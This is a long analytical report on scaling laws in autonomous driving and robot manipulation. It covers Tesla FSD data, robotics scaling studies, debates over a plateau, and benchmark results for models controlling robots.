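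Tesla may also be learning less from its fleet than the mileage suggests. It told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD on. When the agency requested records of traffic violations, a keyword search returned so many irrelevant items that in January 2026 Tesla still had 8,313 records to review by hand, according to NHTSA (2026). Tesla added structured logging of the reasons for disengagements only in version 14.3.2, years later than a company with a well-organised system for learning from its fleet would have. These problems are a reason not to judge the value of Tesla's data by miles driven, but they are only weak evidence against scaling, because better labels would make the existing data more useful.

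The long tail of rare situations matters less at this stage than people often assume. If the tracker's rate held for Tesla's whole fleet, drivers would make about 20,000 critical takeovers every day, and the fleet would already have encountered failures that common many times. Progress since version 13 has also been faster than the simple long-tail formula predicts. With a = 2, a fivefold reduction in failures would take about 25 times as much driving, but Tesla's total mileage only roughly tripled. Larger models, a better choice of training clips or new training methods must have contributed. The long tail should matter more once Tesla has fixed the common mistakes, and could then make the last few doublings in Roth's forecast much slower than the recent ones.

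Caution explains some of the robotaxi service's slow expansion, since Tesla adds cars gradually and restricts them to approved areas. It doesn't explain the missed forecasts, because Tesla had strong commercial reasons to remove the driver years ago. It couldn't do so because customers still had to take over every few hundred miles. Caution also doesn't affect whether scaling works, though it can hide progress that has already happened.

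Tesla's next release should help distinguish between these explanations. Ashok Elluswamy said in October that version 15 would soon give customers the same software as the Cybercab. He also said the first customer cars could join the robotaxi fleet around the second quarter of 2027, inside Tesla's approved areas and under its fleet management. Until then, customers will use the robotaxi software on ordinary roads with current hardware. If they still have to take over every couple of thousand miles, the robotaxis' record will be due more to where Tesla lets them drive than to how well the software has learned.

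## Do robot manipulation models improve predictably with scale?

Robots that handle objects have no public record like Waymo's or Tesla's, so the evidence on whether they improve with scale comes mostly from experiments. Some experiments measure only how closely a model predicts recorded movements. Others measure how often the robot succeeds at a task, which takes longer because a person has to reset the objects after every attempt.

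### What 327 papers add up to

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, looked for scaling results in 327 papers on robot models and on language models that control robots. Only 13% of the papers tested a system at more than one scale. From these the researchers extracted 424 small studies, each of which follows one system on one task as its data, model size or training compute grows. About half had at least three data points, and to each of those they fitted the formula:

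error rate = (A/D)^α + E

The error rate is the percentage of attempts that fail, D is the number of demonstrations (or the model size or compute), and E is a floor. They then averaged the exponents. The table compares these averages with the exponents for language from the Chinchilla formula.

| What grows | Studies | Average exponent, robots | Exponent, language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 131 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
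| Model size | 34 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Training compute | 24 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Sartor and Thompson conclude that robots improve much faster with scale than language models do, because the robot exponents they found are larger than Kaplan and colleagues' exponents for language models, which are all below 0.1. But Sartor and Thompson's formula includes a floor, meaning a level of error that scaling can't remove, and Kaplan's doesn't. The Chinchilla formula for language models also includes a floor, and its exponents are close to the robot ones. The match is probably partly luck, since the robot exponents describe failed attempts and the language model exponents describe a loss.

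The averages are also less reliable than they look. A formula with three adjustable numbers can pass exactly through three points on a flattening curve, so it means little that power laws fitted the studies better than straight lines did. The researchers kept only exponents between 0 and 1, which excludes any study where more data or a larger model made the robot worse. All the compute results come from a single paper, which varied the length of training. Half of the studies covered a tenfold range or less, and the tasks had little in common.

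The average data exponent was 0.39 on tasks the robot had seen in training and 0.16 on unfamiliar tasks. At those rates, halving the failure rate would take about six times as many demonstrations for familiar tasks and about 90 times as many for unfamiliar ones. The two groups contain only 15 and 27 studies and cover different tasks, so the exact gap could easily change.

### More rooms or more repetitions

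A pooled average can't show which kind of data a robot lacks. Lin and colleagues (2024) tested this question directly in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, using over 40,000 demonstrations and more than 15,000 trials on a real robot arm. People recorded the demonstrations with camera-equipped hand-held grippers, so they could work in any room without a robot.

The team concentrated on two tasks. In one, the robot picks up a capped bottle, tilts it over a mug and sets it down on a coaster. In the other, it puts a computer mouse on a mouse pad, facing forwards. The team recorded about 120 demonstrations in each of 32 rooms, with a different set of objects in each room, and trained models on between one and 32 of these room-and-object pairs. They tested each model 40 times in eight new rooms with new objects. A tester who didn't know which model was running gave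 up to three points for each step of the task, and the team rescaled the total so that a perfect performance scores 1.

| Rooms in training | Score, pouring | Score, mouse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 32 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The gap between the robot's score and a perfect 1 shrank roughly as a power law in the number of rooms in the training data. More demonstrations in the same rooms helped much less. In the mouse task, about 450 demonstrations from four rooms gave a score of 0.39, and the same number spread over 32 rooms gave 0.85. In another experiment, with 64 sets of objects in 16 rooms, the pouring score was 0.78 after 800 demonstrations and 0.73 after 6,400.

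Lin and colleagues therefore recommend recording in as many rooms as possible, with one set of objects and about 50 demonstrations in each. They tried this on two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected all the data in one afternoon. Success rates in the eight new rooms were 88% for the towel and 90% for the charger, compared with 85% for pouring and 93% for the mouse. With 40 trials per task, a measured rate of 90% could mean a true rate of about 76% to 97%. Results also varied widely between rooms, and the pouring robot succeeded every time in four of them but only twice in five attempts in another.

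Increasing model size helped only in the part of the network that interprets images. Enlarging that part in two steps raised the pouring score from 0.66 to 0.81 and then to 0.90. Enlarging the part that generates movements didn't help, and the largest version did slightly worse.

Choosing a training method by prediction error would have led the researchers to the worse one. They compared adjusting all of the image network's parameters with a less demanding method that adjusts only a small add-on. The add-on method had the lower prediction error, 0.0049 against 0.0060, but its robot scored 0.72, compared with 0.90 for the other.

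### From 90% to 99%

Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time and a customer needs 99%. The failure rate has to fall tenfold, from 10% to 1%. If the failure rate is proportional to D^−α, where D is the amount of training data, the robot needs 10^(1/α) times as much data.

| Exponent | Where it comes from | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | Lin and colleagues, mouse task | 29 times as much |
| 0.39 | Sartor and Thompson, familiar tasks | about 370 times |
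| 0.28 | Sartor and Thompson, all tasks | about 4,200 times |
| 0.16 | Sartor and Thompson, unfamiliar tasks | about 3 million times |

In the mouse task, the fitted line reaches a score of 0.90 at 41 rooms and 0.99 at 1,191, as Lin and colleagues forecast. At 50 demonstrations per room, 1,191 rooms would require about 60,000 demonstrations. Their four collectors covered 64 room-task combinations in an afternoon, so recording at that pace would take about 19 afternoons, although finding nearly 1,200 different rooms might take longer. That is practical for one job, but much less so if every household job needs its own 1,191 rooms. The study didn't test whether data for one task helps with another.

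The calculation assumes that enough data would remove every failure. If 0.5% of attempts would fail however much data the robot had, cutting the failure rate from 10% to 1% would mean cutting avoidable failures from 9.5% to 0.5%, a factor of 19. The mouse task would then need about 74 times as much data, rather than 29 times. If 1% of attempts would always fail, no amount of data would be enough. Such a floor could come from something the camera can't see, or from small errors in the recorded hand positions, which the team mentions as a limitation of its grippers. The team left out a floor because it couldn't estimate one from only six data points per curve.

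The calculation also treats the score as a success rate, but the pouring robot scored 0.92 when it succeeded 85% of the time. But the forecast may be too pessimistic, because the measured points fall faster than the fitted line at the end. Going from 16 rooms to 32 cut the mouse task's gap by 62%, compared with 38% per doubling on the fitted line.

### Small models that stop learning

Lin's team trained on a few thousand demonstrations at a time. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* described training on 270,000 hours of people handling things in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company compared models with 1, 6 and 7 billion parameters by how well they predicted the next movement in a long task that none of them had trained on. The smallest model soon stopped improving, while the largest kept improving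 with more training.

Generalist calls this ossification, a term language researchers use when small models stop absorbing new data. Those researchers had observed it in models with around 10 million parameters. Because it appeared in a robot model a hundred times larger, Generalist suggests that physical skill has a higher model-size threshold than language, and cites Moravec's paradox.

The Chinchilla formula predicts a similar levelling off without any threshold, because extra data can't remove the part of the loss that comes from a model's limited size. NVIDIA's driving models also levelled off. Generalist's evidence for a threshold comes from three model sizes, two of them nearly equal, so the threshold may just be this familiar effect. Either way, a robotics team that tested only a 1-billion-parameter model would have wrongly concluded that more data was useless.

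Generalist also took models trained on different amounts of the main dataset and gave them all the same further training on 16 sets of tasks, from building with Lego to packing fast food. Models trained on more of the main dataset had lower prediction error on all 16. The company fits the error with L(D) = (D_c/D)^α, where D is the number of recordings and D_c and α are constants, and uses the formula to forecast the error on handling clothes after a billion recordings. The formula lets the error approach zero as recordings are added, but some error should remain because people button the same shirt in different ways. The forecast may still be good near the measured range, but a billion recordings could be far enough beyond it for the remaining error to matter.

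The kind of data mattered as well as the amount. Generalist compared eight training datasets from different suppliers and found that prediction errors differed by less than 5%. Combining two kinds of recording from one supplier raised the error on dexterous tasks by about 3% compared with using either kind alone, but improved a second measure of the model's predictions.

Companies without Generalist's supply of recordings have to show their models the same ones repeatedly. The robot maker Astribot's *Mind to Hand* (2025) applies a formula from language research that accounts for this. It replaces the amount of data in the scaling law with an effective amount:

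D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the amount of unique data, R is the number of times the model trains on it again, and R* is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. The first few repeats are worth nearly as much as new data. As repeats increase, the exponential term approaches zero and D′ approaches its upper limit, U(1 + R*). If R* were 10, for example, 1,000 hours of recordings repeated ten times would be worth about 7,300 hours of fresh ones, and further repeats could never raise that above 11,000.

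Astribot fitted this to a model of fixed size, and it closely predicted the loss on held-out recordings. Astribot then altered the lighting and camera angle in the test images. A model trained only on the original images did badly, while one trained on altered images did much better. Astribot didn't connect these losses to success rates, so the fit shows how long to keep training on a given dataset, but not what the robot will be able to do afterwards.

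### When lower error reaches the robot

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues at Meta (2026) trained world models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on public recordings from 12 kinds of robot, including 6,692 hours of recorded actions. The models predict what the robot's cameras will show after a given movement, as a compressed description of the image instead of the pixels. To do a task, the robot uses the model to predict the results of many sequences of movements and picks the one whose predicted result looks most like a photograph of the goal.

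The team plotted prediction error against training compute, which ranged over nearly four orders of magnitude, and fitted curves to the models with up to 2 billion parameters. It then checked how well each curve predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. An ordinary power law with a floor missed by 0.0020 on recordings of a real robot, where the errors were around 0.23. A more flexible formula missed by only 0.0006:

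L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ·ln C)

C is training compute, and γ lets the exponent change as compute grows. The researchers tried four formulas and chose this one because it predicted the large models best, so the 0.0006 error was measured on the same models used to select the formula. A blind test would require a still larger model.

The two formulas give nearly the same error for existing models but different estimates of how much further it could fall. At 10^22 operations, both put the error at about 0.234. More compute could still remove 22% of that error under the power law, which has a floor of 0.182, but only 7% under the flexible formula, which has a floor of 0.218. Zholus and colleagues take the higher floor to mean that their models are close to saturation with the current data and training method. The floor fell when they later changed the training method.

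They did so because prediction error had stopped being a good guide to performance. In simulated kitchens, models with more compute were steadily better at moving the robot's hand to a target. But when a kitchen appliance blocked the direct path, a 300-million-parameter model outperformed a billion-parameter one, and the trend with compute was weak. Training had covered only two steps of prediction from the models' own earlier predictions, and planning a way round an obstacle takes more. When the team extended this to ten steps near the end of training and used sharper images, performance rose consistently with compute.

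Different abilities appeared at different amounts of compute. Simple reaching began to work at about 10^20 operations, reaching while holding an object at about three times that, and getting round an obstacle at about 10^21. No model succeeded at pushing an object towards a target until about 10^22. A company that stopped at 10^21 would have seen the error fall smoothly, but its robot still could not have pushed the object to the target.

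On a real arm, the 8-billion-parameter model grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted it in 50%, and picked it up and placed it elsewhere in 27%. The 4-billion-parameter model managed 60%, 30% and 21%. Success rates rose with model size on all three tasks but remained far below what a customer would accept, and planning with the largest model takes several seconds. π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence that outputs movements directly, placed the object in 53% of attempts but never completed the lifting task. The researchers suspect that the word "lift" was rare in its training data.

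A developer can also scale the general model of images and text that most robot models start from, without changing the robot data. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) connected the same movement-generating network to general models with 2 billion to 552 billion parameters, which they kept fixed during training. They trained each version on the same 303 recordings of a two-armed robot plugging in a phone charger. The versions with the smallest and largest general models had almost identical prediction errors on recordings not used in training, 0.0095 and 0.0094, but the robot inserted the plug in four of ten attempts with the smallest and nine of ten with the largest.

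With ten attempts each, a gap at least this wide would appear about 6% of the time even if size made no difference, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. When the team moved the charger or the power strip away from the usual positions, the models succeeded in five and eight of 15 attempts. A version of the much smaller π0.5, which had already trained on a lot of robot data, succeeded in eight of ten attempts with the usual positions and seven of 15 with the new ones. The additional robot data seems to have made up for most of the difference in size.

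In simulation, the largest model, with 552 billion parameters, needed fewer demonstrations. With five per task, it completed 77% of one set of tasks, while the smallest model completed 39%. But the smallest model had not finished learning, and it reached 70% after eight times as much training on the same demonstrations. The largest model also comes from a different developer than the others and receives more detailed image input, so some of its advantage may not be due to size. It needed four data-centre graphics cards to produce a batch of movements in about a fifth of a second.

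### How GEN-1 reached 99%

Generalist also tested the link between training data and success for GEN-0. In blind evaluations, models with more general training succeeded more often after the same 5.6 hours of recordings for the target tasks. The best results, up to 99% in some cases, took over 550 hours of task recordings.

In April 2026, GEN-1 reached 99% with about an hour per task. Generalist published a comparison for three jobs.

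| Task | No general training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The widely quoted 64% for GEN-0 is the average of these three tasks. Generalist doesn't say how many trials the percentages are based on, but it describes long runs in which nobody had to step in: over 1,800 blocks packed, over 200 vacuum cleaners serviced, 200 boxes folded, more than 100 phones packed and 86 T-shirts folded. In a sixth task, a robot sorted car parts into kits for more than an hour.

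If a robot completes 200 jobs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1.5%. For 100 jobs, the limit is about 3%. The block-packing run is much stronger evidence, because a robot with a 1% failure rate would almost never complete 1,800 in a row. These limits hold only if the company didn't pick its best run from several. A robot can also drop something and pick it up again during a run "without intervention", which is fine for a customer as long as the job gets done.

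GEN-1 differs from GEN-0 in more than scale. Its general training data nearly doubled, to over half a million hours. At the average data exponent of 0.28, that increase would cut a failure rate of 36% to about 30%. The actual rate fell to 1%, which would require an exponent of nearly 6 if data were the only cause. Generalist also used more compute, but doesn't say how much. It says it also improved the general training, added reinforcement learning and a form of human guidance, and changed how the model runs on the robot. The company says GEN-1 is more accurately called a system than a model.

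The jump from 64% to 99% is good evidence that robots can become reliable at simple jobs, but weak evidence for any scaling law. It also shows that forecasting from an exponent alone is risky. Someone who applied the average exponent to GEN-0 in November 2025 would have expected 99% to require hundreds of thousands of times as much data, but Generalist reached it in five months.

### A thousand robot bodies

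Developers can also vary the robot itself. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) generated 1,012 simulated robots with two, four or six legs and varied their proportions, knees and joint limits. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate controller for each robot, then trained one network to imitate all the controllers. They held out a fifth of the robots for testing.

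Training on all the available bodies instead of 5% of them raised the reward on unfamiliar bodies by up to a factor of two. For robots with four or six legs, the reward levelled off at around 100 training bodies, but for humanoids, which fall over more easily, it was still rising when all the bodies were used. Adding bodies helped much more than adding data from the same bodies, just as adding rooms helped more than repetition in Lin's experiments. The final network also walked on two real robots, a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a humanoid H1, without any training on them.

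This experiment tested walking, which simulators reproduce better than handling objects. The robots used no cameras, and the bodies used for testing came from the same generator as those used for training. The result makes it more plausible that pooling data from many robot hands will help, but nobody has run an experiment on hands at this scale.

### How these laws differ from those for language

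Kaplan and colleagues measured loss over seven orders of magnitude of compute. The RoboJEPA models cover nearly four, the widest range among these robot studies. Lin's team varied the number of rooms by a factor of 32. Many curves fit a short range of data about equally well but can differ widely beyond it, as the two RoboJEPA formulas do.

Success also takes much longer to measure than loss. A language researcher can average the loss over millions of words in minutes. To measure a 1% failure rate to within about a fifth of its value, a robot has to fail around 100 times, which takes 10,000 attempts. At one attempt a minute, testing one model on one task takes a week of nonstop work. The number of attempts needed grows as robots approach the reliability that customers want. This is a practical reason to use prediction error, even though it did not reflect the difference between four and nine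 successful insertions.

Language researchers usually test a model on unused text from the same sources as its training data. A household robot has to work in kitchens that aren't in its training data, and the evidence for steady improvement is weakest in such unfamiliar settings. In ScaleVLA's simulations, changing the objects or the scene cut the largest model's success rate from about 97% to 45%. Models with 2 to 32 billion parameters succeeded between 23% and 31% of the time, with no clear gain from size.

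Robotics also lacks an agreed unit of data like the token. Robot developers count hours, recordings or demonstrations, but in Lin's experiments the number of rooms and objects predicted success in new places much better than the number of demonstrations. If that holds at larger scales, the number of different homes and workplaces in Generalist's recordings will be a better predictor of how well its robots work in a new kitchen than the recordings' total length, half a million hours.

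## What workshops and benchmarks say about a plateau

A plateau is a lasting slowdown in improvement even as data and compute keep growing. Engineers use the word for a model's loss, its benchmark scores and its reliability in use. Any one can level off while the others keep improving.

### Three kinds of plateau

A model's loss can approach an irreducible floor. Suppose the loss is 1.0, the floor is 0.8, and each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the remaining difference. After three such increases, the loss has fallen to 0.94, 0.90 and then 0.87. On logarithmic axes, these points bend as Waymo's loss curve does, though Waymo's researchers doubt that irreducible error is the main cause of the bend in their curve. A bend is better evidence of a true floor if models with other designs and richer inputs all level off at the same loss.

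Scores can also level off because they are close to a benchmark's maximum. If a model's failure rate starts at 20% and halves every year, its success rate rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and then 97.5%. The yearly gain shrinks from 10 points to 2.5, even though the failure rate is still halving. When a benchmark is saturated in this way, many different models score just below the maximum but still differ on harder tests.

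The plateau that matters most to customers is in reliability, where the number of miles or jobs between failures stays flat over several software releases while the machines do the same work and the developer keeps adding data and compute. This is hard to establish because failures are rare. It takes about 230 failures with each of two releases to distinguish a 20% difference in failure rate from chance, so a flat line based on a few dozen failures could hide a lot of progress. Chance can also produce an apparent change, and it probably explains most of the FSD tracker's drop between versions 14.1 and 14.2.

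### What roboticists have argued about

OODA Loop's *Will Scaling Solve Robotics?* reproduces the opening of an IEEE Spectrum essay about the debate that dominated the 2023 Conference on Robot Learning, which more than 900 people attended. The debate was over whether training a large network on a very large dataset is a feasible way to solve robotics, and ChatGPT's success had made it topical. The essay is concerned with a general-purpose robot that could do a wide variety of tasks in any home or office.

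A workshop at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, debated a stronger claim the same year, that scaling models and data size is sufficient for deploying robots in the real world. The speakers were Suraj Nair, Jesse Thomason, Masha Itkina and Fei Xia. A roboticist could accept that scaling is feasible but deny that it is sufficient, because a deployed robot also needs suitable hardware, safety checks and someone to repair it.

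The best-known debate closed the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) in Atlanta in May 2025. Six roboticists discussed whether data will solve robotics and automation, with Ken Goldberg as moderator. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* summarises their arguments. Daniela Rus said that physics gives clean models of controlled environments, but that the models' assumptions fail outside those environments. Her team puts sensors on volunteers to record their movements, gaze and fingertip pressure while they cook. Russ Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers once had to program.

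Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park defended mathematical models. Kaelbling warned of systems that work "until they suddenly don't". Billard argued that robots face endless variation with little real-world data, and that scaling without an underlying structure could produce brittle systems. Park wanted to build in principles of motion and force that robots may not fully learn from data. Animesh Garg favoured a hybrid, and described robots trained on raw data that struggled with unusual cases a physics-based model could have predicted.

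Most of the audience reportedly leaned towards "false". Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues published the debate in *Science Robotics* in August 2025 as *Data will solve robotics and automation*. Even the speakers who argued for data did not defend simply enlarging existing models. Tedrake said that applying large language models directly to robots isn't enough, and that robots also need to sense force and touch. He expected the field to need both data and models. The speakers disagreed about which should lead. The arguments reported by CSAIL include no measurement of progress slowing down.

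At least some former sceptics have since moved towards data. After the debate, a roboticist who used to prefer modular planning wrote in *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* that data will solve robotics "eventually". The essay gives much of the credit to cheaper equipment. A kit with four arms for recording demonstrations now costs a bit over $30,000, about as much as a single robot arm used to. The roboticist still expects human demonstrations to run out, after which robots would have to collect data themselves. *ICRA 2025 was bigger and more serious*, from the same newsletter, reports less emphasis at the conference on massive models that solve everything, and more on hardware and mobile robots.

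In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer also describes changing his mind. He chose some of the tasks, including inserting a key and spreading peanut butter, because he thought a robot would have to feel forces to do them. Robots beat the test within months. Physical Intelligence's robots did these tasks with cameras alone, after training on demonstrations. "I wildly underestimated what's possible," he says of vision and simple grippers. Only a few people have changed their opinions in these examples, but this designer did so after his own test gave the opposite result to the one he expected.

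### Driving tests and the human score

In driving, NAVSIM shows how a benchmark runs out of room. It takes the path that a model plans for the next four seconds of a recorded scene and scores it as

collisions × road × (5 × progress + 5 × margin + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each part of the score ranges from 0 to 1. "Collisions" is 1 if the car causes none, "road" is 1 if it stays on the drivable area, and "margin" measures whether it keeps clear of an imminent crash. Progress accounts for nearly all of the gap between the human score of 94.8 and a perfect 100. It has 5/12 of the weight, so the human drivers must be making only about 87.5% of the possible progress.

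DriveZero has matched the human score, and DriveVLA-W0 comes close. DriveVLA-W0's collision score is 0.7 points below the human one, which lowers its overall score by about 0.7 points, but a progress score 1.7 points higher can offset that loss.

At 30 mph, a car covers about 54 metres in four seconds. If it crashed in 0.7% of such stretches on ordinary roads, it would crash about every five miles. The real rate would be much lower, because NAVSIM favours difficult scenes and its other road users follow their recorded paths, so they can't get out of the way. Still, a system could score close to a human and drive far worse, so a plateau near 95 would mean little.

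Other driving tests leave more room for scores to improve. In Bench2Drive, a model drives 220 short routes in closed loop in the CARLA simulator. Each route is built around one difficult interaction, such as a vehicle cutting in. Waymo selected rare situations, such as unusual roadworks, for its end-to-end driving challenge and had people rate possible paths for the car. Driving well on empty roads isn't enough to earn a good score on these scenes. But the Waymo challenge is open-loop, and Bench2Drive's traffic is simulated, so neither can show whether reliability on real roads has stopped rising.

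### What happens when the camera moves

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that one model succeeded in 96.75% of 2,000 attempts, including every attempt in the group of tasks that tests different objects. The margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points either way, so two models that score 96.5% and 97% may be equally good. Scores are also so close to 100% that a better model could raise them only slightly.

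*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) keeps the tasks but changes the scene around them. Without further training, the *RoboSeed* model succeeded about 80% of the time. The table compares this model with the baseline model in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026).

| What changes | *RoboSeed* model | World-modelling baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 94.9% | 96.0% |
| Background | 94.1% | 92.9% |
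| Wording of the instruction | 83.9% | 91.4% |
| Camera position | 65.7% | 48.2% |
| Robot's starting position | 60.8% | 51.4% |
| All types of change | 80.0% | 71.8% |

Both models perform well when the lighting or background changes but badly when the geometry changes. If the camera moves, a model gets the object's position wrong, and if the arm starts somewhere else, its path ends in the wrong place. A model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) succeeded only 9.8% of the time with a moved camera, a drop of 78.8 points, even though it outperformed every other model in the comparison on noisy images. The standard LIBERO score does not show this sudden failure, which Kaelbling warned about.

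Changes in training affect these weaknesses. In the world-modelling study, adding a training objective based on a separate image model raised the success rate with a moved camera from 48% to 58%, though the rate with a different starting position fell slightly. More varied recordings might help further, because training with only one camera position does little to teach a model that the position can change.

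*LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tests faults familiar to people who install robots, including a badly calibrated camera, a table at the wrong height and motors that respond too strongly or too weakly. Training on altered images didn't protect models against faults that leave the images unchanged. A developer who responded to poor LIBERO-Plus scores by varying only the training images could therefore raise the score a lot and still have a robot that fails when its motors wear.

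### One model, many scores

General-purpose language models can now control robots without robot-specific training, by interpreting camera images and issuing commands or writing code. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 12 simulated benchmarks. With enough time and access to demonstrations, the model exceeded 95% on the LIBERO tests and reached about 90% on two sets of navigation tasks.

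Its score depended heavily on the conditions. This is clearest on RoboDojo, a harder set of tabletop tasks. In the table, π0.5 is Physical Intelligence's model with additional training on RoboDojo.

| Who controls the robot | Success on RoboDojo |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, correcting moves that π0.5 proposes | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra, after studying demonstrations | 30% |
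| Both of these together | 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra, after studying demonstrations, with up to ten times as many steps | 82% |

GPT-6 Astra's parameters were the same throughout. Someone could conclude from the 16% alone that language models are poor at controlling robots, or from the 82% alone that RoboDojo is nearly solved. The extra steps help because the model often detects a failed grasp and tries something else. Tedrake saw similar recovery in his apple-slicing robot.

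The simulator, though, pauses while the model computes. RoboDojo's standard limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement, and GPT-6 Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing it. Even on LIBERO-Long++, where it succeeded more than 97% of the time, each attempt took nearly an hour and cost about a dollar.

Performance also depends on the form of the commands. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on RoboDojo fell from 16% to 10% when it had to set joint angles directly instead of specifying where the gripper should go. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control the joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that can already move the robot.

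Specialised robot models still have some advantages. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test in which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.3% and GPT-6 Astra 76.0%. Language models did better than specialised ones at following instructions and at spatial understanding, but one specialised model beat all four language models at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. In one task, a language model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly. Once the testers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands.

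### Real robots and long household tasks

GPT-6 Astra was also tested on eight real robots, without demonstrations. It picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials, about as reliably as in simulation. It folded cloth in two of four trials on one arm and completed a navigation and search task in nine of 23. It failed in all 11 attempts to insert a plug, on three robots. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 24%, so it rules out reliable plug insertion but doesn't show that the model can't do the task. Other robots have learned to insert keys and plugs, but they learned from demonstrations.

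More time helps much less on a real robot than in simulation. A hard contact can trigger an emergency stop that ends the trial. On one robot, repeated grasping heated a finger joint to 62 °C, and on another, an overheated torso ended both attempts at collecting flowers. But when a two-armed robot held a flower above a vase and its camera couldn't see the opening, GPT-6 Astra moved the free arm until that arm's camera could, a step that human demonstrations rarely include.

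Long household jobs are harder still. BEHAVIOR, which simulates activities such as cooking bacon and putting things away, was one of the two tests on which GPT-6 Astra scored lowest. Its tasks require dozens of movements in the right order, and one dropped jar can undo several minutes of work. BEHAVIOR's checks also miss some failures. They count bacon as cooked once it reaches a certain temperature, so a robot can burn the bacon or leave the stove on and still pass.

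The team built a simulated flat where time keeps running while the model thinks. Asked to put groceries away, GPT-6 Astra opened the refrigerator for the milk and left the door open for nearly eight minutes while it dealt with the fruit. While watching an egg cook, it correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but did so about 90 seconds too late, by which time the egg had charred. The researchers describe only a few such runs and report no success rate. These failures would mostly go undetected in LIBERO, where nothing burns and the test ends when the object is in place.

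A faster model would prevent the failure with the egg but might still forget the refrigerator. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* also lists two other current limits, lower reliability than established robotic systems and delays between commands. Its author suspects that developers can overcome them.

### A humanoid in a simulator and another in a factory

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gives language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model gets five practice episodes and can keep only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout. This tests whether a model can learn a task quickly, which a benchmark with thousands of demonstrations can't test.

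| Model | Episodes completed out of 100 | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing melodies on a toy piano, doing sums on an abacus and fitting parts onto a cart from a conveyor. It completed 31 of the 70 episodes in the other seven tasks. Every model could walk to a goal without disturbing the packages on the way. But in 90 attempts at the dishwasher, all the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. The 61% average combines tasks that the best model has mastered with tasks that none can do, so a better model could raise it considerably without learning to do laundry.

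The best recent factory result comes from Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, released in November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable model for turning images and instructions into actions. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 used the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them into containers in the order the line needed. Another model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The success rate was 96%, but Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts or how long they took.

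If 96% is the success rate for each bracket and failures are independent, the robot has a 0.96^10, or about 66%, chance of completing ten in a row. To complete ten in a row 99% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.9% per bracket. If 96% is instead the success rate for a whole container of ten, the robot already succeeds with about 99.6% of individual brackets. The failure rate differs tenfold between the two readings, so we can't tell from the published figure how close the robot is to factory use.

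A robot that fails on 4% of brackets, but always notices and can retry each one once, would complete ten in a row about 98% of the time if the second attempt is independent of the first. Noticing and correcting mistakes may therefore help a factory more than a small gain in first-time accuracy. A retry works only if the failed attempt leaves the bracket within reach.

The laboratory results show rapid improvement over an earlier model. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% at moving a mug from a hook to a table, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Across more than 200 tasks, grouped by type, success rose by 30% to 100% relative to the earlier model. Google DeepMind hasn't said how much of this improvement came from more data or compute, so the results are evidence against a plateau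 but not for a particular scaling law.

### Is progress slowing?

The best scores on LIBERO and NAVSIM have little room to rise, but tests with changed scenes and separate collision scores still reveal large weaknesses. Failures at laundry and plug insertion are low scores at one moment, so they don't show a plateau, which would require scores to stay flat over time.

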